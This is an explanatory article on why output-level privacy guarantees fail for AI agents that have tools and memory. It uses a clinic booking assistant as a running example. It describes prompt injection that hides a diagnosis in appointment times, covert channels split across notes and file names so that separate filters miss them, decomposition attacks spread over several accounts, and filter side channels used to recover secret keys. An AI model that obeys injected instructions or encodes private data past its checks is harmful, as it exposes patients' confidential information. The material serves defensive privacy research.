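# Why output-level information guarantees fail for agents with tools and memory

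## What is an output-level information guarantee?

An output-level information guarantee is a promise about what a language model's final text reveals. For example, a hospital may want replies that never name a patient, or a publisher may want a model that cannot recite a novel. Developers support these promises by checking each reply with a filter, testing how often the model reveals a given fact, or providing a mathematical proof.

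These guarantees began with chatbots. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in systems that work with data, describes the older setting, in which a user typed a question, the model answered and the interaction ended. The interaction stored nothing and used no outside data, so a developer could enforce privacy just by filtering the model's answer before returning it. Language models now also search, run code, keep notes and write to one another, and each of these puts information somewhere other than the reply.

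### Agents, channels and observers

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result as new text, and repeats this until the task is done. Many actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. An agent may also have persistent memory, meaning text or data that it writes in one session and reads in a later one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an agent that reads email, consults a calendar and drafts a reply. Even for this task, the agent has to bring information from different owners into one context, the text the model works from at each step.

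A clinic might use an assistant to book appointments. The assistant can open patient records, search the web, run short programs, keep notes and exchange messages with other organisations' assistants. Patients, relatives and employers' health desks all send it requests. The clinic cannot be sure who will read a reply, so it sets one rule, that the assistant must not reveal a diagnosis.

A channel is anything an observer can see that varies with a secret. The assistant's reply is a channel if it differs depending on whether the patient has Parkinson's disease. A search query, a stored note or a two-second delay can also be a channel. The observer is the party whose knowledge the guarantee limits, and is defined by the channels it can see. A relative holding the patient's phone sees the reply and when it arrived, while a search company sees only the queries.

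Leakage is how much an observer's knowledge of the secret improves after seeing a channel. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question halves the number of candidates, and it takes about 13.3 halvings to get down to one, so a randomly chosen PIN holds about 13.3 bits. An observer who learns that the PIN is even gains one bit and still faces 5,000 candidates. One who learns the first digit gains about 3.3 bits and faces 1,000. A diagnosis can hold much less information than a PIN. Whether a particular patient has Parkinson's disease is at most one bit, so a channel far too narrow to carry a sentence can reveal it completely.

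Security researchers divide unintended channels into side channels and covert channels. A side channel reveals information as a by-product of how a system works. For example, if the assistant takes longer to answer whenever it consults the neurology records, the delay is a side channel. A program creates a covert channel when it passes information through something not meant for communication. This could happen if the assistant reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to book neurological patients at ten past the hour and everyone else at twenty past. The appointment time would then reveal whether someone is a neurological patient, even though every confirmation looks ordinary. Planting such an instruction is prompt injection, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines as causing a model or application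 to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions.

The same signal can serve as a side channel or a covert channel. An engineer can estimate how much a side channel leaks by watching the system in normal use. But in a covert channel the attacker chooses the encoding and can change it, so measurements of normal use give little idea of how much information could get through.

### Four families of guarantee

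Text filters and judges inspect a reply before the reader gets it. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that marks personal details in a text so that software can mask them. Its eight categories include names, addresses, phone numbers, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's sample email, placeholders replace the sender's name and phone number, while the subject line about second-quarter planning is unchanged. No category covers medical conditions, so the clinic would have to train the filter further to catch a diagnosis. OpenAI advises human review in medical work.

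Other filters assess what a response means. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a guard that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that the response has become unsafe, so the application can cut the reply off mid-sentence. The guard may fire too early, on an opening that would have turned out harmless, or too late, after the reader has seen the harmful part. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) instead uses a general language model to check the output, and disclosure of confidential information is one of the things it is meant to block. Both kinds of filter are designed to keep whatever their designers listed from reaching the person who reads the reply. They have been tested on labelled examples but not proven to work. *HaloGuard 2.0* explicitly excludes tool calls, actions and retrieved documents from its scope unless they appear as text in the response.

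Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses something. In *Position*, a paper about terminology, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for a strict sense, in which the developer names a set of training documents and produces a model that is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one that never had them. Developers of large models can rarely meet the exact form of this mathematical standard. Much of the work called unlearning has a looser aim, such as a model that refuses or fails to answer questions on a topic, and developers test for this with a fixed set of questions. The looser aim is also imprecise. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Strict unlearning protects the chosen training data even from someone who inspects the model's weights,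 the numbers that training sets, whereas the looser version protects a fact from people who ask about it in roughly the ways the test did.

Differential privacy limits how much one record in a dataset can change the distribution of what an organisation releases. The organisation adds calibrated random noise, so that any given result is almost as likely with a person's record as without it. This limit is proved, and it holds against anyone who sees the release, whatever else they know. The noise makes the results less accurate. NIST, the US standards institute, says that small groups, such as three patients at a clinic who share a rare disease, stand out more and may need more noise. NIST has also published guidelines to help organisations evaluate vendors' claims about their products.

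For a language model, the noise is added during training, and the guarantee covers the training data. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe a Google model trained this way from the start. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text at most. Two copies of the same sequence count separately, so a fact that appears in many documents gets weaker protection than a fact that appears in one. The researchers also warn against adding noise only during fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, because whatever the model memorised earlier stays exposed.

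Information-theoretic limits start from the observer's beliefs. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who wants the answer to a forbidden question and has some confidence in the right answer before asking the model anything. Leakage is the gain in that confidence after the conversation, and the guarantee caps the expected gain over a stated number of exchanges. The number matters because an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones and combine the answers. This is a case of the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are each harmless alone together disclose a secret. For example, a caller to the clinic could ask which department Anna Berg is visiting, how long her appointment is and which leaflet she should read.

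A system can enforce the cap by randomly returning empty replies, more often when the worst-case leakage is high. The cap provably holds under assumptions about the attacker's initial beliefs and how many questions the attacker may ask. Honest callers also receive empty replies.

### Four shared assumptions

In practice, guarantees from all four families tend to assume that the observer sees only the final text, that the model is the only source of knowledge, that someone can count the interactions, and that nothing carries over between sessions. Few need all four assumptions, and some hold up better than others when an assumption fails.

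Filters depend most on the assumption that the observer sees only the final text. An agent produces other data before it answers. Lahjouji and Colaco list the query it writes, the rows it gets back, the arguments it passes to a tool and the text it puts in its notes. A logging service or a tool provider with access to these steps can read data that never reaches the answer. The user, meanwhile, sees less of the work as the agent does more of it alone. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) argues for analysing leakage by the channels an observer can watch, since a list of where data is stored does not settle who can see it. Differentially private training does not depend on this assumption, because its limit covers the weights themselves and so applies even to someone who downloads the whole model. But the limit protects only training data, and the diagnosis that the clinic wants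 to protect is in a record that the assistant opens during the booking.

Unlearning relies on the model being the only source of knowledge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* that researchers mostly test an unlearned model on its own, while the people who deploy it may connect it to web search or a document store. A provider that has released the weights cannot control whether they do. Inside an organisation, information removed from a model may also survive in search indexes, caches, long-term memories and the state of tools, any of which can bring it back, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They therefore distinguish three operations that people easily confuse: deleting a stored record, suppressing an answer, and removing the record's influence. Natanzi and Tang conclude that each location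 needs its own defence. For example, protection against leaks of memorised training data does not stop a search function from giving documents to the wrong user.

An agent may send dozens of queries to serve a single request, which can make them harder to count than questions a person types one at a time. Under differential privacy, each query uses part of a fixed allowance, and Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for that allowance across a whole session as an open problem. A limit over a stated number of exchanges also requires someone who can count them all, including those that an attacker spreads over several accounts.

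Output-level guarantees often depend on an unstated assumption that nothing carries over between sessions. A filter that checks each reply by itself doesn't account for earlier conversations. If the agent has persistent memory, a detail that one patient gave on Monday can shape its reply to somebody else on Friday.

### One booking, step by step

Telling a leak from a proper disclosure takes more than knowing whether the information is secret. A neurologist who tells a laboratory that a patient has Parkinson's disease is giving ordinary care, but telling the patient's employer the same thing is a breach. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference by judging each flow of information against the norms of the setting in which people shared it, including the roles of sender and recipient. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*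 similarly sorts privacy incidents by whose data is involved, who ends up viewing it, and what part the model played. A filter that applies one list of forbidden words to every recipient cannot make these distinctions.

Anna Berg has Parkinson's disease and takes levodopa, a drug that doctors prescribe mainly for it. Her employer's health desk, which does not know this, asks the clinic to book her a fasting blood test.

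The assistant first opens her record to check for anything that affects the appointment. Its query and the returned rows pass through the clinic's database and probably into a log, which an administrator or an outside monitoring firm may read. The assistant may also have permission to open every record in the clinic, although this task needs only one. Lahjouji and Colaco list such broad permissions as one reason privacy is harder to enforce for agents, since a misdirected agent can reach far more data than the request requires.

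After finding the levodopa, the assistant searches the web to learn whether a patient should take the morning dose before a fasting test. The query sends the drug's name outside the clinic in plain words, and the search company can see which network sent it. If the assistant opens a result, that site's operator also learns of the visit, and the page's text enters the assistant's context along with any instructions hidden in it.

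To find a free slot, the assistant writes a short program that loads the week's appointment file. Files usually have no access rules of their own, so the program reads every patient's row, not only Anna's. An error message may print some of those rows into a log. If the clinic rents the machine that runs the program, the machine's owner also handles the file. A program with an open network connection could send the file anywhere. Engineers use the term "egress" for data leaving a system for an outside destination.

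The assistant then saves a note for later sessions that reads "Berg, early slots, levodopa at seven." It may retrieve this note when it handles a request from the health desk or from another patient with a similar name. If Anna asks the clinic to delete her data, the clinic can delete the note only if someone knows it exists.

Anna also needs a lift, so the assistant messages the booking agent of a patient-transport firm. The firm needs an address, a time and a warning that she may need help on the stairs. If the message also gives the reason, it discloses her diagnosis to another organisation, against the norms under which she shared it with her doctor. Neither Anna nor the health desk sees this exchange, and the clinic sees only its own side. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, identifies seven pathways by which private data can travel, including the final output. An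 audit that checks only the final output misses internal pathways such as messages between agents and shared memory.

The reply to the health desk goes out last. It gives the appointment as Tuesday at 8:10 and asks that Ms Berg not eat beforehand. It mentions no disease, so a filter would be right to pass it. The health desk can still see how long the reply took, and if it books for many employees, it can compare her wait with theirs. If the page the assistant opened contained the instruction about ten past and twenty past, anyone who knows the code can also read the diagnosis from the appointment time.

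## Which steps in the formal guarantees fail for an agent?

Information-theoretic limits and differential privacy have proofs, whereas a filter that lets through the reply to Anna Berg's employer is supported only by test results. The proofs remain correct when a model has tools and memory, but each depends on conditions, such as a known number of exchanges or a dataset that nobody reads directly. An agent often violates these conditions, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which one fails.

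### A cap on what an attacker can infer

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each question has a set of forbidden replies, and the attacker scores 1 for a reply in that set and 0 for any other. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, fit this description, and a filter that recognised every forbidden reply would stop them. An inferential adversary wants information, however it is worded. This attacker's score is how much its confidence in the forbidden answer increases.

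In a decomposition attack, an inferential adversary splits the forbidden question into harmless ones. The attacker's own model writes these smaller questions and can read one round of replies before writing the next round. In 2024 tests, now mainly of historical interest, small attacking models extracted more from a filtered Llama model this way than with a standard jailbreak. On biology questions, for example, decomposition scored 0.95 and the jailbreak scored 0.43.

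The score in those tests was the leakage about the correct answer:

leakage = p₁ × log₂(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation, and p₁ is the confidence afterwards. The logarithm is base 2, so the result is in bits. The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. Multiplying by p₁ gives about 0.03 bits for the first and 2.9 bits for the second.

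A guarantee has to cover replies that the model has not yet given, so it limits the average leakage over all of them. A mechanism is a rule that may change or withhold replies. It provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions and for every attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a stated set. Only increases in the attacker's confidence in forbidden answers count as leakage. If the clinic forbids revealing whether Anna has Parkinson's disease, both answers are forbidden, and the expected leakage equals the mutual information I(S;Y), the standard measure of how many bits a channel Y reveals about a secret S.

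Checking every possible set of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues start from a cap of ε on a single exchange and prove a composition theorem:

total expected leakage ≤ k × ε + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much each reply has in common with the earlier ones beyond what the secret explains. It is zero if the secret alone determines every reply, or if the replies are independent given the secret. The theorem applies to mechanisms that treat each exchange separately, because an attacker can always open a new conversation where the mechanism has no history.

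Suppose the clinic caps each exchange at 0.05 bits and expects 40 exchanges. The total is then 2.0 bits before the dependence term. If the assistant also makes 25 tool calls that the observer can see and the clinic did not count, k rises to 65 and the total to 3.25 bits, about as much as the first digit of a PIN reveals. A yes-or-no diagnosis contains at most one bit, and the total reaches one bit after 20 exchanges, so from then on the cap no longer rules out full disclosure of the diagnosis.

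Even 3.25 bits is optimistic, because that figure holds only if each tool call also stays under 0.05. A mechanism that changes only replies does not limit what a search query contains, and a single query that names levodopa can reveal almost the whole diagnosis.

### Counting exchanges across accounts

The theorem also requires k to include every exchange whose results the attacker can combine. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a service cannot always tell this from the requests it receives. For example, three strangers might each ask one harmless question, or one attacker might ask the same three questions from three accounts. If the requests look identical in both cases, any rule based on them must treat the cases alike, even though only the attacker gets all three answers.

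More analysis of the same requests does not help. A service can compute risk scores, summaries or draft replies from them, but none of these adds information about what happens to the answers elsewhere. This follows from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that a calculation on some data cannot reveal more about a secret than the data already did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the service needs something else, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), however, found that a monitor comparing many conversations helped, although decomposition attacks still often got past it.

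The data-processing inequality covers only calculations that use the data already received and, at most, randomness unrelated to the secret. It still applies when an attacker thinks longer about the clinic's replies, but not when the attacker's agent looks up Anna's social media posts, because the posts are new evidence.

### The price of answering at random

Glukhov and colleagues' mechanism randomly replaces replies with empty ones. The probability of a real reply is ε divided by the worst leakage a single unprotected reply could cause, capped at 1. If the worst leakage is one bit and ε is 0.05, the system answers protected questions 5% of the time, so on those questions it is on average 5% as useful to honest callers.

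The more exchanges are counted, the less often the clinic can answer. To keep the total at one bit over 40 exchanges, again leaving out the dependence term, it would have to lower ε to 0.025 and answer only 2.5% of the time. Over 65 exchanges, it could answer only about 1.5% of the time.

The count matters because a caller can repeat a question. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a real reply, a caller who asks the same yes-or-no question 40 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. With 65 attempts, the chance is 96%. If the caller began with no idea of the answer, the expected leakage is 0.87 bits after 40 attempts and 0.96 bits after 65. The theorem's caps of 2.0 and 3.25 bits are correct but protect very little.

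The proof also needs a safe reply from which an attacker learns nothing. The empty reply qualifies because the system chooses it at random, without looking at the secret. If a system refuses only when the answer is sensitive, the refusal can disclose information, as *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) points out.

An agent may already have leaked information by the time it returns an empty reply. The health desk learns nothing from the reply, but the search company already has the query about levodopa.

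Glukhov and colleagues also prove that keeping leakage below ε limits how useful any mechanism can be. An honest user can learn a lot only if the information they want differs from the forbidden answer, or if the reply would make an attacker more confident of something permitted. A nurse who asks about Anna's levodopa needs the same fact that Anna's employer must not have. The clinic can help the nurse and refuse the employer if it knows who is asking, but the theorem's mechanism treats both callers the same way.

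### Two channels that reveal nothing alone

The dependence term can be the whole leak. The chain rule of mutual information shows how leakage from two channels, Y and Z, combines:

I(S;Y,Z) = I(S;Y) + I(S;Z|Y)

The last term is what Z adds for someone who has already seen Y, and it is never negative. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) uses the rule to split the leakage from encrypted messages into contributions from their sizes, directions and timing. An attacker can record sizes first and add the other measurements later. The order changes how much each measurement seems to contribute, but not the total.

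Z adds nothing if it copies Y, but it can also add far more information than it reveals by itself. Let S be 1 if Anna has Parkinson's disease and 0 if she does not, and suppose an observer considers both equally likely. Let R be the result of a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. The first channel shows Y = R. The second shows Z = S xor R, which is 0 if S and R match and 1 if they differ.

| Secret S | First channel Y = R | Second channel Z = S xor R |
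|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y alone is a coin flip, and Z alone is also 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whether or not Anna has the disease. But Y and Z differ exactly when S is 1, so someone who sees both learns S. I(S;Y) and I(S;Z) are therefore both zero, while I(S;Z|Y) is one bit. In the composition theorem, k × ε is also zero, and the dependence term contributes the entire bit.

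An injected instruction could make the clinic's assistant do this by writing R into a shared note and Z into the last digit of a file name. If one filter inspected only the notes and another only the file names, both would correctly report nothing about Anna's health. Only a check that examines both channels together could detect the leak.

The dependence term can rise even when nobody is attacking. For example, two replies that both mention Tuesday share something that the diagnosis does not explain, which raises the term even though neither reply reveals more about the disease. An agent that works from one long context and a persistent memory will produce many such overlaps. The clinic would have to estimate them all to use the theorem, and the resulting cap could still be too high to be useful.

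The definition of information censorship also fixes the k questions in advance, while an agent usually chooses each query after reading the last result. This makes no difference to the maximum leakage if queries are unlimited, according to *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015). It can make a large difference when queries are few. For example, someone who may only ask whether a four-digit PIN is above a given number can find it in 14 questions by halving the range each time, but a list written in advance would need all 9,999 possible questions to be sure of finding it. A leakage limit proved only for fixed lists may therefore be too low for an agent.

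### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one person's record, which researchers call neighbouring datasets. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases a result. In the standard definition, given by Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set T of possible results:

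Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

Here ε limits the factor by which one person's record can make any result more likely, whereas in the censorship theorem it counted bits of leakage. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1, and if ε is 1, it is about 2.7. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, typically no more than one in a million. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

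Steinke illustrates the need for noise with an employer who pays for staff healthcare and sees how many employees are receiving cancer treatment. The count contains no names, but if it rises on the day a new person joins, the employer can guess that the new person is receiving treatment. Adding independent noise to each count hides the change.

Each release uses up some privacy. If a clinic runs several procedures on the same data, with independent randomness for each, the ε of the combination is the sum of their individual ε values. This is because the probability of a series of results is the product of their individual probabilities, so the factors e^ε multiply and the exponents add. To publish ten counts with a total ε of 1, the clinic can give each count an ε of 0.1, but each then needs ten times as much noise as it would if published alone with an ε of 1.

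Steinke shows that no better general rule exists for pure differential privacy. But in his example the worst case happens only if all the noise values are positive, which becomes very unlikely as the number of releases grows. Allowing a small δ therefore permits a lower total. Session-wide accounting, which Lahjouji and Colaco call an open problem, means computing this kind of total for queries that an agent chooses as it works. *AVEC* (2025) cites work by Rogers and colleagues on privacy odometers, which track the running total, and privacy filters, which stop further releases at a preset limit.

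Differential privacy also still holds after post-processing, meaning any calculation that uses only the released result. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes, gives a short proof. Any set of final results corresponds to the set of released values that lead to it. The inequality already holds for those released values, so it holds for the final results too. An agent can therefore search the web about a noisy statistic, run code on it or send it to other agents without using more of the privacy allowance.

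### Reusing the noise

Post-processing can protect an agent's conversations if the agent never goes back to the original data. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents RootGuard, which works this way. In the paper's setting, a patient's agent sends laboratory values to an outside service that calculates a health risk. RootGuard adds noise to each value once, stores the noisy version, and uses it for every later request. If the service requests a quantity that depends on several values, RootGuard calculates it from the stored noisy values.

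The usual alternative is to add fresh noise to the true value for every request. A service that asks repeatedly can then combine the answers to estimate the original. In one test, the error in the reconstructed values fell from 21.8% after one request to 6.2% after 16. With RootGuard, further requests gave the service no new information. The same problem can arise without an attack. A patient who sends a glucose reading to two services, with fresh noise each time, doubles the ε.

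Calculated quantities can leak even faster. Suppose a private value x lies between 1 and 100 and the service requests 1/x. When x is near 1, a small change in x changes 1/x by a large amount. If fresh noise is added to 1/x, two nearby values of x can therefore be up to about 100 times easier to tell apart than expected from ε. RootGuard avoids this by calculating 1/x from the noisy x.

Reusing the noise also made the results more accurate. Under the same total allowance, each value needs less noise because fewer releases share the allowance. On eight medical formulas, the average error was 7.8% with reused noise and 20.3% with fresh noise. Anshumaan and colleagues found the same pattern in 21,600 sessions in which a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, made the tool calls.

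RootGuard depends on the software correctly identifying every private value before the conversation starts, and Anshumaan and colleagues assume that it does. The method also suits numbers better than non-numerical facts. A slightly wrong glucose reading may still give the right risk category, but an assistant asking whether a patient can take levodopa before a blood test needs the drug's actual name.

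### When a later step reads the original data

The post-processing theorem covers a step that calculates f(M(D)), where f can be anything but takes only the released result as input. An agent with database access may instead calculate f(M(D), D), which also depends on the original data, so the theorem does not apply. Dwork (2011) makes this condition explicit in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, writing that the analyst must accept that "raw data can never be accessed directly."

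Suppose the clinic publishes a noisy count of patients who take levodopa. The assistant can quote the count in a report or use it to plan staffing without further privacy loss. If the assistant then requests a second noisy count, the theorem on combined releases applies, and the two ε values add up.

If the agent opens Anna's record and repeats what it contains, it outputs "levodopa" with probability 1. With a neighbouring dataset in which her record lists no medication, that probability is 0. No finite ε can satisfy the inequality unless δ = 1, which would guarantee nothing. The published count keeps its guarantee, but the combination of publishing the count and repeating the record has none.

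Private training does not cover a record that the assistant first reads during the booking. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) defines private training by comparing the models that could result from two neighbouring training datasets. A model could therefore satisfy the definition and still copy everything in its context word for word. Lahjouji and Colaco describe other private methods that developers can use for retrieved documents and for examples in a prompt, but each method has its own guarantee and its own limit on privacy loss.

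### How other components can void a proof

Before agents became common, Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an ordinary part of a machine-learning system could invalidate a privacy proof. They studied deduplication, in which developers remove repeated or nearly repeated items from training data. Deduplication usually improves privacy, because models are more likely to memorise items that appear many times, but the researchers used it to find out whether a particular image was in a training dataset.

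Researchers added 256 altered images to the dataset. Each was similar enough to the target image to count as its duplicate, but the altered images were too different from one another to count as duplicates. Deduplication removed all of them along with the target if it was present, and kept them all if it was absent. Two datasets that differed by one image before deduplication therefore differed by 256 afterward. By testing how the trained model responded to the altered images, an attacker could infer whether the target had been in the dataset.

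The proof for private training covers a difference of one item in the data that reaches the training step, so it does not cover a difference of 256. When the stated ε was 1, 1.5 or 3, an attack by Debenedetti and colleagues showed that the real values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. An ε of 1 limits the factor in the definition to about 2.7, while an ε of 7.5 allows about 1,800. The training algorithm had no bug, and its proof was correct for the data it received. For the guarantee to protect the data that the developer originally collected, the proof would have to cover deduplication too. The researchers still recommend deduplication, because leaving repeated data in place is a greater risk in practice.

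*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls common mistakes in implementing the mathematics "privacy hazards". An output filter can create such a hazard by revealing whether a piece of text is in the training data. Some code assistants check replies against their training data and block any that repeat it exactly. Any text the model produces while the filter is on was therefore not on the blocked list, and if the model cannot complete a pattern that appears several times in the prompt, the filter has probably blocked the completion.

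Debenedetti and colleagues used this behaviour to recover secret cryptographic keys one piece at a time. They put 1,000 keys on a filter's blocked list without training the model on them, and recovered about 90%. Each key took roughly 340,000 queries on average. The model could not have memorised the keys, so the leak came from the filter alone. Differentially private training would not have helped, because the filter consulted the original data after training.

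Filters that compare requests from different users can leak those requests. One defence against attackers with several accounts recorded everyone's queries and rejected any that closely matched an earlier one. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 images that other users had already sent and 1,000 new ones, and used the rejections to tell the two sets apart without error. A clinic that compares questions across accounts to count exchanges could have the same problem, since a caller might learn from a refusal that someone else had asked about Anna.

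Agents add search indexes, caches, logs and stored notes, any of which may use private data outside the part of the system that a proof covers. The table lists the conditions discussed above, the agent features that can violate them, and the part of each theorem that still holds.

| Assumption | Agent feature that breaks it | What remains of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Someone counts every exchange | Tool calls, helper agents and several accounts | The cap on each exchange, and a total for the exchanges that someone counted |
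| The mechanism controls everything the observer sees | Search queries, files and messages that bypass the reply | A cap on leakage through the reply alone |
| Replies are independent for someone who knows the secret | Shared context, persistent memory and coordinated channels | A valid cap that includes the dependence term, which may be too high to help |
| The attacker's initial beliefs belong to a stated set | Web searches that give the attacker new evidence about the secret | A cap for attackers whose beliefs stay within the set |
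| The questions are fixed in advance | A loop that chooses each query after reading the last result | The cap for fixed lists of questions; choosing as it goes may reveal more in a few steps |
| Later steps use only the released result | Direct access to a database or file | Protection for the original release; further private releases add to ε, while copying raw data has no finite limit |
| The private information is in the training data | Records that the agent opens during a task | Protection for the training data only |
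| No other component consults the private data | Filters, caches and monitors that depend on it | A proof for the isolated component; the whole system needs its own |

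## Can an output that passes a text check still give away a secret?

A filter that inspects only replies will miss search queries and stored notes, and it can also miss a secret that leaks through the reply itself. A secret in an agent's context can change the wording, length or numbers in an answer about something else. The answer may look harmless to a reader and to the filter, but someone who knows how the model behaves can sometimes infer the secret from it.

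### How a secret affects an unrelated answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The calculation uses the whole context, including records and notes unrelated to the request, so changing any of them can change the probabilities, usually by a small amount.

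The effect is sometimes large enough to notice. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". In all 13 models they tested, irrelevant details like this tended to shift the answer towards related concepts.

Telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably stop its output from giving the secret away. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and chose which one went with a given word. No story contained its secret word, but the second model chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

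When told more strongly to avoid anything associated with the secret word, most models steered their writing away from its meaning. When the secret was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall and speeds off in his car. With GPT-5.4, the reader now chose correctly only 9% of the time, so reversing its choices would have given the right answer 91% of the time.

A secret can affect an answer only if the answer can vary. Short jokes leaked nothing. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the reader could learn almost nothing about the secret word from the joke.

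### Guessing a secret from ordinary replies

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a predicate inference game. A predicate is a statement about the context that is either true or false, such as "this patient takes levodopa". The attacker sends the model ordinary requests, sees only the text replies that any customer would see, and guesses whether the statement is true.

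Before the game, the attacker practises on the public version of the same model. Because the attacker writes these practice contexts, they know whether the statement is true in each one, and can estimate how likely a given reply is in either case. During the game, they multiply the likelihoods of the k replies they receive:

L(b) = P(reply₁ | prompt₁, b) × … × P(replyₖ | promptₖ, b)

Here b is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the attacker guesses whichever value gives the larger L. A reply that is 1.2 times as likely when the statement is true as when it is false is weak evidence. But 20 such replies, if the model generates each one separately, are together about 38 times as likely when the statement is true.

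Nobody can list the probability of every possible reply, so Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models, called decoders, to guess secrets from replies. They put a random number in the instructions of eight proprietary models and told each model to keep it private. All eight refused every direct request for the number. The researchers then made harmless requests, many for lists of random numbers, and had the decoders guess each digit of the secret number from the replies.

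Decoders recovered one-digit secrets perfectly from six of the eight models. They also recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time from Opus and 44% of the time from Gemini. With eight digits, they recovered at most 41% of individual digits, compared with 10% by chance.

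Decoders had much less success with Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. They could usually read a single digit from Grok 4.1 Fast and sometimes from GPT-5.4 nano, but did no better than chance on either model at four digits or more.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers report the most successful combination of prompt and decoder for each model and length. The 82% result also required a series of requests. The attacker guessed the first digit, asked for random numbers beginning with that digit to guess the next, and repeated this until the last digit. With fixed prompts, recovery from Opus was 44%.

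Practising for the four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. However, the attacker pays this only once per model and can then use the decoder against many of that model's users. Only the model's provider sees the practice requests, so the clinic would have no warning.

Fairoze and colleagues also tested an attacker who used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode an identity number in its replies. This often worked, but the attacker creates that covert channel on purpose. The evidence that secrets leak inadvertently comes from the other results, which required only ordinary requests.

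### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

The researchers' proposed explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids producing it even by chance. Suppose the secret is 42 and an attacker asks for 1,000 random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99. If the model chose among the other 99 with equal probability, each would almost certainly appear at least once, and only 42 would be missing. Real models produce some numbers more often than others, so the attacker needs a decoder that has learned these patterns.

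Fairoze and colleagues define suppression as:

suppression = 1 − (how often the model produces the secret / how often chance would produce it)

A fair choice among 100 numbers produces the secret 1% of the time. If the model produces it 0.3% of the time, suppression is 0.7. A value of 1 means the secret never appears.

Across the eight models, the ranking by suppression closely matched the ranking by leakage, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. But most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest models, the correlation was 0.50, which means little with only three models. GPT-5.4, for example, suppressed the secret slightly more than Opus but leaked less.

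Better evidence comes from placing several numbers of the same length in the context and telling the model to protect one. Decoders recovered the protected number from most models far more often than chance, but never recovered the unprotected numbers that often. This also suggests that the attack needs an operator who has marked a particular value as secret.

A realistic setting weakened the attack on most models. When the secret was one line in a memory file, among other personal details and numbers, the decoder recovered 3% of two-digit secrets from Opus and 1% from GPT-5.4, where chance is 1%. With an explicit "secret code" and few other numbers, the rates were 38% and 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about 60% of its secrets even from the cluttered file. These runs used secrets that the decoder had not seen in training, which may partly explain why all the rates are below the 100% in the main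 test.

More forceful instructions can also increase the leak. On Opus, a decoder identified 64% of digits when the instruction was a long confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it was a single short line. The decoder was trained on a different instruction, so that mismatch could explain part of the difference. Gemini leaked heavily under every wording.

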